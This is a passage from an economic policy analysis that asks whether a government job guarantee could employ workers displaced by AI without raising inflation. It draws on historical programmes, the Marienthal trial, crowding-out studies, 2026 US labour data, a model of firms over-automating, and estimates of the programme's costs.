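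*Social Protection in a Crisis: Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas* (Galasso and Ravallion, 2004) estimated the effect on employment by comparing participants with similar applicants who had not yet joined the programme. It concluded that the programme reduced unemployment, but that as many participants came from outside the labour force as from unemployment. Many people who did not meet the official conditions also got in. The paper did not measure the effect on prices or private wages.

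A rich country with a stable currency would not face a shock like Argentina's. But Argentina's experience shows how quickly a government can hire on a large scale, and how easily a programme for the unemployed draws in people who were not looking for work. It provides almost no information about skilled workers, because the jobs required few skills and paid very little.

### The New Deal

The largest American programme, the Works Progress Administration (WPA), ran from 1935 to 1943 and employed 3.3 million people at its peak in late 1938. It mostly hired people local officials had certified as needy, normally only one per family. The monthly wage varied with region and skill. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted it to exceed relief payments but not be so high that people would refuse private jobs.

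Prices rose by about 11 percent between 1933 and 1937, even though the official unemployment rate, which counted relief workers as unemployed, never fell below 14 percent. Romer (1999) argues in *Why Did Prices Rise in the 1930s?* that a 1933 law allowing industries to agree on minimum wages and prices kept mass unemployment from lowering prices, and that very rapid growth then raised them. The WPA did not exist for the first half of those four years. When it more than doubled its workforce during the recession of 1937 and 1938, consumer prices fell by about 2 percent.

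The government hired millions of people in a deep slump without visible inflation. That fits the claim that public hiring can bring people into work without raising prices, but almost any policy would have avoided inflation in those conditions. It also doesn't show how such hiring would affect prices at full employment, which the United States reached only with the war.

*The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market During the New Deal* (Neumann, Fishback and Kantor, 2010) tracked large American cities month by month and found that private employment fell and private earnings rose after an unexpected increase in work relief. The results suggest that employers had reason to complain at the time that relief jobs made it harder to recruit, even with unemployment at levels few rich countries have seen since.

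The New Deal is also one of the few cases old enough for researchers to follow participants over their lifetimes. The Civilian Conservation Corps housed young men in camps, where they planted trees and built parks for $30 a month, most of which went to their families. In *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, Aizer, Early and colleagues (2024) linked enrollees' records to census, army, pension and death records. Men who served longer did not find work more easily or earn more in the first years afterwards, but they grew taller, lived longer and earned more over their lives. Men who stayed in the camps may have differed from those who left early. Aizer and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this, but length of service was not randomly assigned.

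Better food and health care for poor teenagers probably explain part of the benefit, so a 45-year-old accountant should not expect the same from a public job. *Public works programs and labor market outcomes* (2024), a review by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, covers more recent schemes in low- and middle-income countries. These schemes raise participants' employment and earnings while they last, but usually not several years later. Participants do often keep larger savings and more assets.

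The WPA is a closer precedent for office workers than any of the newer programmes, because it ran projects for clerks, teachers, writers and musicians. It paid them more than it paid labourers, using the kind of graded pay scale that Mitchell rejects.

### A guaranteed job in one Austrian town

The best recent evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna. Its Marienthal district became famous in the 1930s, when sociologists described how community life had declined under mass unemployment after a factory closed. In October 2020, the regional employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Participation was voluntary, and staff tailored each job to the participant. The jobs paid at least the minimum set by Austria's collective wage agreements.

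Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the trial with three comparisons. They first sorted the 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose who in each pair would start first. This let them compare people who had a guaranteed job with people still waiting for one for a few months. Next, they compared the whole town with a weighted average of similar towns. They published this method in advance so that they could not pick a flattering comparison afterwards. Finally, they compared the participants with similar unemployed people in those other towns.

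Participants were better off financially and reported greater well-being, but their physical health did not improve and their preferences did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply. Total unemployment fell slightly less, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that other residents lost work.

Kasy and Lehner found that people still waiting to start work also reported greater well-being, higher status and a stronger sense of belonging than similar people in other towns. The third comparison was needed because comparing early starters with later ones understates the full benefit if the prospect of a job already makes people feel better.

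A permanent guarantee might reassure people with private jobs in a similar way, since they would know that dismissal wouldn't leave them unemployed. This worries critics such as Sawyer, who expect workers with less to fear to ask for higher pay. The Austrian trial can't show whether they would, because the people who felt better were unemployed and had no employer to bargain with.

A trial in one town also cannot test inflation. If 60 people each had an extra €800 a month, they would spend much of that €48,000 in Vienna or online. Supermarket chains set most prices for a whole region or country, so a tin of soup would cost the same in Gramatneusiedl as in the comparison towns even if the programme had a tiny effect on the average price. Collective agreements set minimum pay across entire industries, and no union would base its demands on 60 jobs. The European Central Bank would not change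 its policy because of them either. A national guarantee would increase spending and competition for workers everywhere at once, so there would be no unaffected town to compare with.

The same limits apply to the finding that nobody else lost work. Firms near Vienna can recruit from a labour market of more than a million people, so losing a few dozen possible applicants makes no difference to them. The well-being results should carry over better, because they depend more on how a job affects the person who holds it. They may still differ for people who have just lost office jobs, because a modest public job gives income and status to someone who has been out of work for years, but a former manager might experience it as a loss of both.

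### Public and private jobs across countries

The most pessimistic estimate of crowding out comes from ordinary public employment in rich countries. *Public Employment and Labour Market Performance* (Algan, Cahuc and Zylberberg, 2002) used data from OECD countries for 1960 to 2000. On average, every 100 new public jobs were associated with the loss of about 150 private ones. Total employment fell by about 50, unemployment rose by about 33, and about 17 people left the labour force.

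Public hiring can destroy more jobs than it creates in two ways. If a city opens a public nursery, parents may leave the private one, which then lays off its staff. If public jobs are better paid or more secure, people hold out for them, so private firms have to raise wages and some cut jobs. Higher taxes to pay for the new posts may add to the losses. Algan and colleagues found that public hiring significantly crowded out private jobs only in countries where public services closely replaced private ones and public jobs were more attractive.

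Behar and Mok (2013), in *Does Public-Sector Employment Fully Crowd Out Private-Sector Employment?*, found a loss of about one private job for each public one across a wider group of rich and developing countries. Kim and colleagues found a similar result for American federal hiring between 1980 and 2008. Cause and effect are hard to tell apart in all such comparisons, since governments sometimes hire because private jobs are disappearing.

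A job guarantee differs from the civil service in both respects that Algan and colleagues identified. Its wage would be low, and most designs keep it away from work that private firms already do. It also offers a place to anyone who asks, so nobody needs to stay unemployed while waiting for one. The figure of 150 lost jobs is therefore a poor forecast for a job guarantee. Similar losses would be more likely if a government raised the pay to suit displaced professionals and gave them work like their old jobs, such as bookkeeping or translation, in competition with private firms.

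If the programme paid only $15 an hour, an office worker who used to earn $35 would take a 57 percent cut in hourly pay, whereas participants in Addis Ababa earned more per hour than they had before. Many displaced office workers would probably look for other private work first. But a universal offer would also be open to care workers, cooks and shop assistants, for whom $15 might be a raise. Private employers could then have to pay more to fill low-wage jobs, even though AI had eliminated higher-paid ones. How much more would depend partly on whether former office workers were willing to take the jobs that others left.

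## Does AI displacement create the idle labour that the claim assumes?

The claim that public hiring can avoid inflation assumes a supply of people whom private employers do not want. By the end of 2026, AI had not put many people in the United States in that position. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, and mass displacement was still hypothetical.

### American jobs at the end of 2026

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly one American worker in 800 over three and a half years. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Announced cuts also vary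 widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts that employers linked to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts that month, but only 1,265 in October.

The effects are easier to see among particular groups. A Stanford study from August found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been (reported in Faisal 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Firms can cause such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, which a count of layoffs would miss. In June, the California Governor's Office (2026) reported that researchers at the California Policy Lab saw no evidence of large-scale AI layoffs in the state but did see patterns worth watching in the Bay Area and among graduates in exposed jobs. Goldman found that workers aged 35 and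 over were hit hardest and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

Economists disagree about how much idle labour the US has. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026) describes hiring as stalled. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the country was at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. In the same article, Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and pointed out that wages had risen 3 percent in a year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Weinberg's view is hard to reconcile with that slow wage growth, since employers competing for scarce workers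 normally have to raise pay.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by about a million over the year. Even if that whole million wanted jobs, unemployment would be only about 4.6 percent. A job guarantee that opened in these conditions would probably draw many of its workers from low-paid jobs or from outside the labour force, as the programme in Addis Ababa did.

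Goldman forecasts much more displacement than has appeared in the data so far. If AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent, up to 9 percent of workers could lose their jobs during the transition, and slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). Goldman had earlier estimated that AI would displace about 15 million workers over a decade, which would average 125,000 a month. That is more than eleven times its estimate of the net loss in June.

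AI could cause unemployment on that scale in two ways, which would affect prices very differently. Laid-off workers might spend so much less that other firms lose customers and cut jobs too. Or spending might hold up, but laid-off workers might lack the skills employers want.

### When layoffs reduce demand

Suppose an office worker who earned $1,400 a week loses the job to AI and receives $400 in benefits. The worker stops eating out, and the restaurant lays off a waiter whose job AI could not have done. If this happens widely, waiters, kitchens and shops all stand idle. Extra spending can then bring people back to work without much pressure on prices, so the claim that hiring can bring full employment without inflation is strongest in these conditions. Tax cuts and lower interest rates also work well in them. Public hiring would still give jobs sooner to the people employers usually hire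 last, but it would no longer be the only way to raise employment without inflation.

One might expect firms to stop laying people off before they run short of customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why they might not. In their model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. The other symbols are:

- w is the wage for a task, c is the cost of having AI do it, and s is the saving, w − c.
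- k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the business rises as a firm automates more.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the product.
- η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers get back from new jobs, benefits or other sources.

Each layoff reduces spending on the product by:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the market equally, so the one that lays somebody off loses only ℓ/N in sales and its rivals lose the rest. It compares the full saving with its own small part of the loss, which gives:

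share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k

share that would maximise their joint profit = (s − ℓ)/k

In an example with ten firms, w = k = 1, c = η = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, each layoff saves the firm 0.70 and removes 0.35 of spending, but the firm bears only 0.035 of that loss. Each firm therefore automates 66.5 percent of its tasks, although all ten would earn more if they all stopped at 35 percent. An agreement to stop at 35 percent would not hold, because a firm that kept to it would give up part of its savings and still lose the spending of workers its rivals had laid off.

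More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent. Better AI also makes the problem worse in this model. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to win customers from the others by automating faster, but the gains cancel out when they all do it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that people could still be better off, since each dollar would buy more.

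### Would paying only the displaced slow automation?

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. It gives firms more customers, but a laid-off worker still loses the same wage and cuts the same 0.35 of spending, so the firms still automate 66.5 percent of their tasks.

A job guarantee replaces part of the pay lost in a layoff, but only for people who take a public job. Suppose 30 percent of displaced workers find new jobs at their old pay, which is one way for η to equal 0.3, and the rest have no income. If the rest used to earn $35 an hour and then take programme jobs at $15, they recover 43 percent of their old pay, and η rises to 0.6. The table compares this programme with a universal payment that costs the same. The price calculation assumes that buyers from outside the sector spend 0.60 for each unit produced.

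| | No support | Universal payment | Public jobs for the displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks each firm automates | 66.5% | 66.5% | 68% |
| Share that would maximise joint profit | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Spending lost with each layoff | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Price of the product (1.10 before AI) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Public jobs narrow the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly, from 31.5 to 18 percentage points. The gap narrows because layoffs do less harm, which raises the jointly best level of automation. But firms also automate slightly more, because each layoff costs them even less in lost sales. A higher η, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe as a direct lever on the problem, therefore reduces the damage from layoffs but not the number of people laid off. In their model, only a tax on each automated task brings firms down to the jointly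 best level. The tax would have to be 0.315 per task without the programme and 0.18 with it.

The two kinds of support have almost the same effect on the price. The model assumes that people with and without jobs spend the same share of any extra income on the product. In practice, people who have just lost most of their pay would probably spend a larger share of any extra income, so public jobs might support demand somewhat better for the same money.

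The last row of the table also shows that the no-inflation claim depends on the starting point. With public jobs, the price is about 11 percent higher than it would be without support, but 12 percent lower than it was before the firms adopted AI. A critic could therefore correctly say that the programme raised prices, and an advocate that it prevented a larger fall.

These results assume that the money comes from outside the sector. If the government instead taxed workers who still had jobs, they would spend less, and much of the benefit to demand would disappear.

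The programme wage could also speed up automation in low-paid work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model so that wages fall as displaced people compete for the remaining jobs. Lower wages reduce the saving from AI, so firms automate less. A job guarantee stops wages from falling below the programme wage and may raise them. If a call centre has to pay $15 an hour instead of $12, and AI could do the work for $6, the saving from replacing each person rises from $6 to $9 an hour. The programme wage is too low to affect a job that pays $35.

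How far demand falls depends on what firms' owners do with the money they save by using AI. The basic model assumes that they spend none of it in the sector. If they spend at least ℓ/s of their profits there, which is half in this example, and fitting AI into the business costs nothing, the loss of demand disappears. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) instead assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that investment absorbs whatever households do not spend. In that model, automation can make wealth far more unequal, but it cannot cause a shortage of customers. Neither model tests which assumption is right.

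American companies have so far been spending heavily. Goldman put annual investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. With that much investment, layoffs are unlikely to have caused a general shortage of demand yet. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't claim otherwise, and present their result as a weakness in the economy that larger layoffs could expose. They suggest watching for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, because cheaper production would normally raise profits.

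### When skills do not match the vacancies

Suppose instead that AI replaces illustrators and customer-service agents while hospitals and building firms cannot find enough nurses and electricians. Total spending is as high as before, but unemployment rises. The NAIRU rises too, because people who cannot do the vacant jobs do little to hold down pay in those jobs.

In the textbook equation used earlier, with b at one half, inflation stays the same if the NAIRU and unemployment both rise from 4 to 6 percent. If the government then uses tax cuts or government purchases to push unemployment back to 4 percent, inflation rises by one percentage point every year, because hospitals and builders bid for each other's staff long before the illustrators find work.

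Hiring the illustrators directly avoids most of that bidding. It also removes little restraint on wages, because the illustrators were not competing for the nurses' jobs. This answers part of Sawyer's objection that programme workers restrain pay less than unemployed people do. The skills mismatch therefore supports the more modest claim that direct hiring raises prices less than purchases do for the same gain in employment.

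The claim that a job guarantee makes inflation steadier has much less support in this case, because hospitals still cannot recruit nurses from the programme. The share of employment in the programme that keeps inflation steady, the NAIBER, would probably rise for the same reason as the NAIRU.

Mismatch depends partly on pay. Many former office workers could work in shops or warehouses, and some would after a few months without an income. Low-wage employers could then fill jobs more easily, which would restrain wages at the bottom. A programme that matched shop wages would remove some of that restraint.

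### Can central banks treat AI unemployment?

Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (February 2026) that in a productivity boom, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". She doubted that the central bank could then reduce unemployment much by cutting interest rates, at least without adding to inflation. Cook thought that education, workforce programmes and other policies outside the central bank's control might work better because they could target the people affected.

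Another governor, Christopher Waller, was less worried. He thought that Citrini Research, which had just published a warning about what AI could do to the economy, had exaggerated the effect on employment, according to LongPort's *Federal Reserve Governor warns*. His view is compatible with Cook's, because he was judging how many people would lose their jobs and she was asking what the Fed could do for anyone who did.

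Cook's argument also implies that a job guarantee could raise prices even if it hires only unemployed people. If AI allows 95 workers to produce everything that 100 used to make, and the owners invest the wages they save, total spending already matches what the economy can produce, yet five people have no work. If the government hires them and they spend their pay, shoppers compete for the same goods and prices rise, as they would after a cut in interest rates. To prevent this, the government would have to raise taxes, or the five would have to make things that people would otherwise buy from firms.

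Even without slack, direct hiring would still raise prices less than a general stimulus would. At 43 percent of the average wage, the five workers' pay equals a little over 2 percent of the private wage bill. Creating five more private jobs through general spending would require demand to grow by about 5 percent, and by more if part of the money goes to employers who need other skills.

### AI's own effects on prices

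AI also pushes prices both up and down directly. Firms that need less labour for each unit can charge less. If Goldman's 15 percent productivity gain arrived evenly over ten years, labour costs per unit would fall by about 1.4 percent a year compared with a world without AI. If labour makes up 60 percent of the price, inflation would be about 0.8 percentage points lower each year. This assumes that firms pass on the whole saving and that wages do not rise to match the higher productivity.

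A reduction of that size would roughly cancel the extra inflation in the Levy Economics Institute's simulation of a $15 job guarantee, which peaked at 0.74 points. Steady inflation after the programme opened would therefore not show that the hiring had no effect, because prices would have risen more slowly without it. A fair test would have to compare countries with and without a job guarantee that adopted AI equally fast.

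In 2026 the upward pressure was stronger. Cook said in September that AI would keep adding to inflation in the near term and that productivity would bring only modest relief within a few years, as Irwin reported in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (2026). The Fed had just raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *库克称AI已从“降息理由”变“加息论据”* (2026) that, by Cook's figures, building data centres had raised the cost of electricity and water by about 5 percent, and companies had spent only a small part of the $2 trillion they had promised to invest in AI. Rising share prices were also encouraging people to spend.

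These pressures are easy to exaggerate. Electricity and water account for perhaps 4 percent of household spending, so a 5 percent rise in those bills would raise the price level once, by about 0.2 percent. Prices of chips, computers and software had risen far more, but Cook attributed part of that rise to buyers shifting money towards AI rather than spending more overall. Imported chips are also made by foreign workers in foreign factories, so the headline sums overstate the strain on American labour.

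Construction is different, because the work has to happen on site. Goldman estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above trend. A job guarantee could not supply many of the electricians these sites need. If its projects involved repairing schools or insulating houses, it would compete for the same skilled workers and materials, pushing up wages and material prices. An AI investment boom can therefore leave some people idle while making it more expensive to employ them on construction projects.

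The AI investment boom may end before the displacement does. Construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and investment could drop if companies decide they have enough data centres. Cook thought that AI investment might be raising the interest rate needed to keep inflation steady, and that this rate could fall later if more of the country's income went to well-off people. Well-off people spend a smaller share of their income, so demand could then become too weak, and the trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe would become more likely.

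Goldman expects the largest job losses to come in a recession. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell sharply in downturns but held steady while the economy grew. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Companies seem to wait until business is bad to replace workers.

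A job guarantee that opened in such a recession would start when workers and equipment were idle, which is when hiring is least likely to raise prices. But the share of routine jobs did not recover after those earlier downturns, so private firms might never rehire many of the people in the programme.

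## What happens if displaced workers never return to private jobs?

Most people who lose a job today find another, and half of unemployed Americans have a new one within three months, according to a 2026 column in the Miami Herald. People whose work a machine has taken over have sometimes done worse. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research on American telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches. Ten years later, they tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. The paper also cites a study of places hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment there generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered those labour markets. Few of the workers who had lost jobs were re-employed.

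Dynan and colleagues consider two scenarios in which AI causes large job losses, without saying how likely either is. In the first, new jobs keep appearing but people struggle to move into them, so about 3 million more Americans are out of work at any time. In the second, displacement is permanent and builds up over thirty years to 6 percent of workers, or about 10 million people in a labour force of 170 million. Wossnig found in simulations that the kind of outcome depends on whether new tasks for people appear as fast as AI takes over old ones, not on the technology alone. Workers in the first scenario would use a job guarantee until they found other work, but many in the second would stay in it until they retired.

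### A pool that fills but does not empty

In the earlier example of a slump and a boom, a labour force of 100 began with seven people in the programme, and a slump added five more. Private firms then hired people back. If firms instead use the slump to replace those five with AI, the programme stays at twelve, and two more such slumps take it to 22. With each worker paid $600 a week, the programme's weekly wage bill rises from $4,200 to $13,200 and never comes down.

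A job guarantee whose workers never return to private jobs still softens each slump, because public spending rises when people lose their jobs. But that spending no longer falls in the boom that follows, so the programme no longer restrains inflation. The large wage bill would not by itself keep prices rising, because high but steady spending does not keep adding to demand. The government would instead have to cool every boom through taxes, budget cuts or interest rates.

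Those measures would also have a more lasting drawback, because they work by moving people from ordinary jobs into the programme. If employers then give the work to AI, each attempt to reduce inflation leaves the programme permanently larger.

The restraint on wages might hold up better. Watts and Mitchell argue that programme workers, unlike the long-term unemployed, remain a credible threat to employees who ask for more pay. This is plausible in occupations that AI has shrunk but not abolished. If a firm still needs ten accountants and fifty former accountants are in the programme, the ten have little power to ask for more. But the fifty have no effect on the pay of nurses, and their accounting skills will be out of date after several years of other work.

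Workers in exposed occupations would also have more to fear from dismissal. In the earlier calculation, a worker who risked 26 weeks in the programme had an expected loss of $1,040. If the stay lasts five years, the expected loss rises to $10,400. Sawyer's worry that a job guarantee would embolden workers is therefore weaker when displacement is permanent. But fear of AI would then be restraining wages, as it would without a job guarantee.

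### The worked example after automation

Doctorow (2020), in *Full Employment*, makes the optimistic case that if private firms do not want to hire people, the government can do so without bidding up wages. That is a good argument about wages, but prices also depend on what the new public employees buy.

Ohtake's model can show both effects. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for one more unit from 1 to 0.75, and everything else in the earlier worked example, including the wage, stays the same. The table gives the results, which are calculations from the model's equations and not a forecast.

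| Situation | Private jobs | Public jobs | Out of work | Price | Government deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 70 | 20 | 10 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| After automation | 60.6 | 20 | 19.4 | 1.15 | 3.9 |
| More public hiring | 70.7 | 29.3 | 0 | 1.15 | 9.3 |
| Purchases of 18.9 units | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.27 | 24.0 |

Automation makes each unit cheaper, so everyone who still has a job can buy 22 percent more. Firms sell more goods but need about nine fewer workers to make them.

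After automation, full employment takes 9.3 more public jobs, up from 4.3, and the price stays at 1.15. If the government buys goods instead, it needs 18.9 units rather than 6, because filling each order takes fewer workers. The price then rises by 10.4 percent, compared with 3.1 percent before automation. Tax cuts cannot achieve full employment, since even abolishing the income tax would leave 3.6 people without work. In this model, automation strengthens the claim that public hiring raises prices less than government purchases do for the same gain in employment.

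The fixed wage matters as much as before, but automation leaves room for pay to rise by about 22 percent before the price returns to its old level of 1.40.

The hiring row is also based on the optimistic assumption that private firms hire about ten of the 19.4 people out of work to make what public employees buy with their wages. Suppose instead that firms can't use any of the displaced workers, and that output is stuck at 56.1 units because the skilled staff who run production are already fully employed. The government then hires all 19.4, and 100 people spend 80 on those 56.1 units. The price rises to 1.43, which cancels the gain from automation. If the new public jobs pay 0.6 instead of 1, the price rises only to 1.32.

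A government could prevent this by raising the tax rate from 20 to 35.5 percent, which would keep the price at 1.15 even if every public job paid the full wage. Each worker could then buy 0.56 units, slightly less than the 0.57 they could buy before automation. But if AI can produce the extra goods without extra staff, the price need not rise and the tax increase is unnecessary. So whether permanent displacement makes a job guarantee inflationary depends more on what limits production elsewhere than on the people in the programme.

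The fall in price is also uncertain. Many office workers are overhead, since a firm needs roughly the same number of them when its sales change slightly. If AI cuts overhead staff by a quarter and leaves the labour for each extra unit at 1, private jobs fall to 59.2 but the price stays at 1.40. Firms in the model base their prices on the cost of one more unit, so they keep what they save on salaries. Full employment would then require either 8.9 more public jobs at an unchanged price or purchases that raise the price by 6.7 percent.

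### From a buffer to a permanent employer

Supporters of the job guarantee have traditionally expected workers to return to private jobs. Tcherneva (2025), in *Democratic Renewal and the Green Job Guarantee*, still described a programme that helps workers move to better-paid jobs when the economy recovers. Six months later, in *After the Wreckage* (2026), she presented the job guarantee as a permanent reform. She still thinks the buffer is useful, but no longer thinks it is the main reason to have a programme.

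Tcherneva no longer agrees that the programme should be as small as possible. She made that case for a country with a well-staffed public sector, which she argues the United States no longer has. Studying Argentina's programme and similar ones also persuaded her that, in practice, governments, councils and community groups don't keep the job guarantee clearly separate from ordinary public employment. Jobs would pay the prevailing wage for the occupation where there is one, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, and would come with health insurance, paid leave and free childcare.

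AI is a minor part of her argument, which is mostly about insecure work and run-down public services. But her design suits permanent displacement better than the older one, because a long stay does not count as a failure. Someone who spent twenty years in the programme would have a proper job with training and a pension.

Paying prevailing wages, however, weakens the older argument about prices, because those wages follow private pay upwards and so cannot anchor it. Tcherneva also welcomes the pressure on private employers, who would have to improve their offers or lose staff. That pressure may be a good reason to adopt the programme, but it also raises firms' costs, and she doesn't estimate how far prices would rise. The simulations by Wray and colleagues don't provide that estimate either, because they assume a single wage of $15 for everybody.

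Mitchell argued that the move away from fossil fuels will require governments to create many skilled, permanent jobs, and that these are "not suited to a buffer stock status". Applied to AI, this would mean a small fixed-wage programme for people between jobs and a separate, larger public service for people whom firms will not hire again. Separating them would protect the price anchor, but a regular public service hires only as many people as its budget allows, so displaced workers would have no guarantee of a place in it.

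### What a permanent programme would cost

Employing ten million people full-time at $25 an hour would cost $520 billion a year in wages. Adding benefits and materials, at the Levy plan's combined 45 percent of wages, would bring the total to $754 billion. That is about 2.3 percent of American GDP, which is about $33 trillion based on Goldman Sachs's figures for AI investment.

But a job guarantee is open to everyone, so other people would join besides displaced workers. The last row of the table adds the 15 million people in the Levy team's larger programme, who would work an average of 32 hours a week.

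| Who joins | Yearly cost at $15 an hour | Yearly cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million displaced workers | $136 billion (0.4% of GDP) | $226 billion (0.7%) |
| 10 million displaced workers | $452 billion (1.4%) | $754 billion (2.3%) |
| 10 million displaced workers and the Levy team's 15 million | $995 billion (3.0%) | $1,659 billion (5.0%) |

The last figure is probably too low, because a $25 offer would attract more private workers than a $15 one. But in the Levy simulation, extra tax revenue and lower spending on benefits reduced the net federal cost to between 60 and 65 percent of direct spending. Direct spending fell from 2.41 to 1.74 percent of GDP between 2019 and 2027, because the wage stayed at $15 while the economy grew. With permanent displacement, the number of workers in the program would keep rising, so the cost might not fall.

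In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of permanent displacement, AI raises productivity growth by 1 percentage point a year, and after thirty years GDP is about 35 percent higher than it would otherwise be. In today's economy, that would be an extra $11.6 trillion a year, about fifteen times the cost of employing 10 million people at $25 an hour. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes paying for a job guarantee out of such gains.

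In this scenario, all the extra income from AI goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would tax it at only about 15 percent under current law. Federal debt after thirty years would still be lower than in the official projection by 49 percent of GDP, partly because much federal spending does not automatically keep up with economic growth. If the cost of the job guarantee grew steadily to 2.3 percent of GDP over the same period, it would add about 35 percent of GDP to the debt, or about 70 percent of that improvement, assuming that the interest rate on the debt roughly matched economic growth. Debt would then be around 160 percent of GDP, compared with 101 percent in 2026 and 175 percent in the official projection.

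Dynan and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may not materialise. It depends on letting pensions fall behind wages and spending on things like roads, schools and defence shrink relative to the economy, which American politicians have rarely done for long. Higher taxes on capital would be a more dependable source of revenue. If the extra income were split between capital and labour within the same rich households, the average tax on it would be 25.9 percent and debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49. The difference, 45 percent of GDP, is more than the whole programme would add to the debt. Wossnig similarly concludes that Britain can afford to support displaced workers only to the extent that it taxes the gains from automation, because income tax revenue shrinks as wages disappear. But higher taxes on capital would discourage some investment and drive some of it abroad.

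A tax that balances the budget does not necessarily hold down prices. If the owners of AI firms would have saved the money, taxing them does not reduce their spending, so the programme raises total spending. This matters little if rich households save so much that demand is chronically weak, which Dynan and colleagues consider a risk in this scenario, because public hiring would then make up for the missing demand each year. But if the owners spend or invest their gains and the economy is already producing all it can, the government would have to hold down prices by taxing people who would otherwise have spent the money.

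### The pay gap for professionals

Wray and colleagues expected skilled workers to use the programme only briefly, because their normal pay would be well above the programme's $15 an hour. That reasoning fails if their occupation no longer exists. A former tax accountant will compare the programme with the best private job still available, which may be in a shop.

Incomes would fall steeply. A full-time programme job pays $31,200 a year at $15 an hour and $52,000 at $25, so someone who used to earn $100,000 would lose 69 percent of their income at the lower wage and 48 percent at the higher one. Mortgage payments of $3,000 a month total $36,000 a year, more than the entire lower wage. If 10 million people fell from an average of $100,000 to $52,000, they would together lose $480 billion a year, so the programme would replace only about half of the spending power lost to displacement.

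Raising the programme wage is a poorly targeted way to help displaced workers because it mostly affects other people. In the hypothetical workforce used earlier, a $25 programme wage raised prices by raising pay for people AI had not displaced. Paying higher rates only to former professionals would avoid this, but Wray and colleagues object that the programme would then compete with private firms for skilled staff. That objection is weaker for skills that firms no longer want, though it still applies to someone who could retrain as a nurse but prefers to stay in a comfortable public job.

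### Should the programme wage rise with productivity?

After thirty years of 2 percent inflation, a wage fixed at $25 would buy only what $13.80 buys now. Workers who spent six months in the programme would hardly notice the loss, but those who stayed for their whole working lives would become steadily poorer while the country grew richer.

Linking the wage to productivity would let programme workers share in the gains. Whether this would raise prices depends on what firms do with their savings. If AI adds 1 percent a year to output per worker and firms pass the savings on to customers, the government could raise the wage by about 5 percent every five years and leave prices roughly unchanged. Without the increase, however, prices would have fallen, and programme workers would have gained anyway because their wage would buy more.

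The case for raising the programme wage is stronger when firms keep the savings, as they do in Dynan and colleagues' scenario of permanent displacement. In that scenario, people who keep their private jobs are no better off after thirty years. If the programme wage rose with GDP, it would go from $25 to about $34 in today's money while private pay stood still, and it would exceed the pay in more private jobs every year. Firms could afford to match it from their large profits, but those with market power might raise prices instead. A government could limit that risk by raising the programme wage only in line with prices and using taxes on profits to give programme workers better services.

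### Housing, energy and land

AI can lower the price of things that people used to make or do, such as software or legal advice, but it can't create more land in the centre of a city. Suppose the average household spends 30 percent of its budget on housing and energy. If those become 15 percent more expensive and everything else becomes 10 percent cheaper, the average price level falls by 2.5 percent. For a programme worker who spends half of a low wage on housing and energy, the cost of living rises by 2.5 percent. A government could truthfully report full employment without inflation while many people in the programme were getting poorer.

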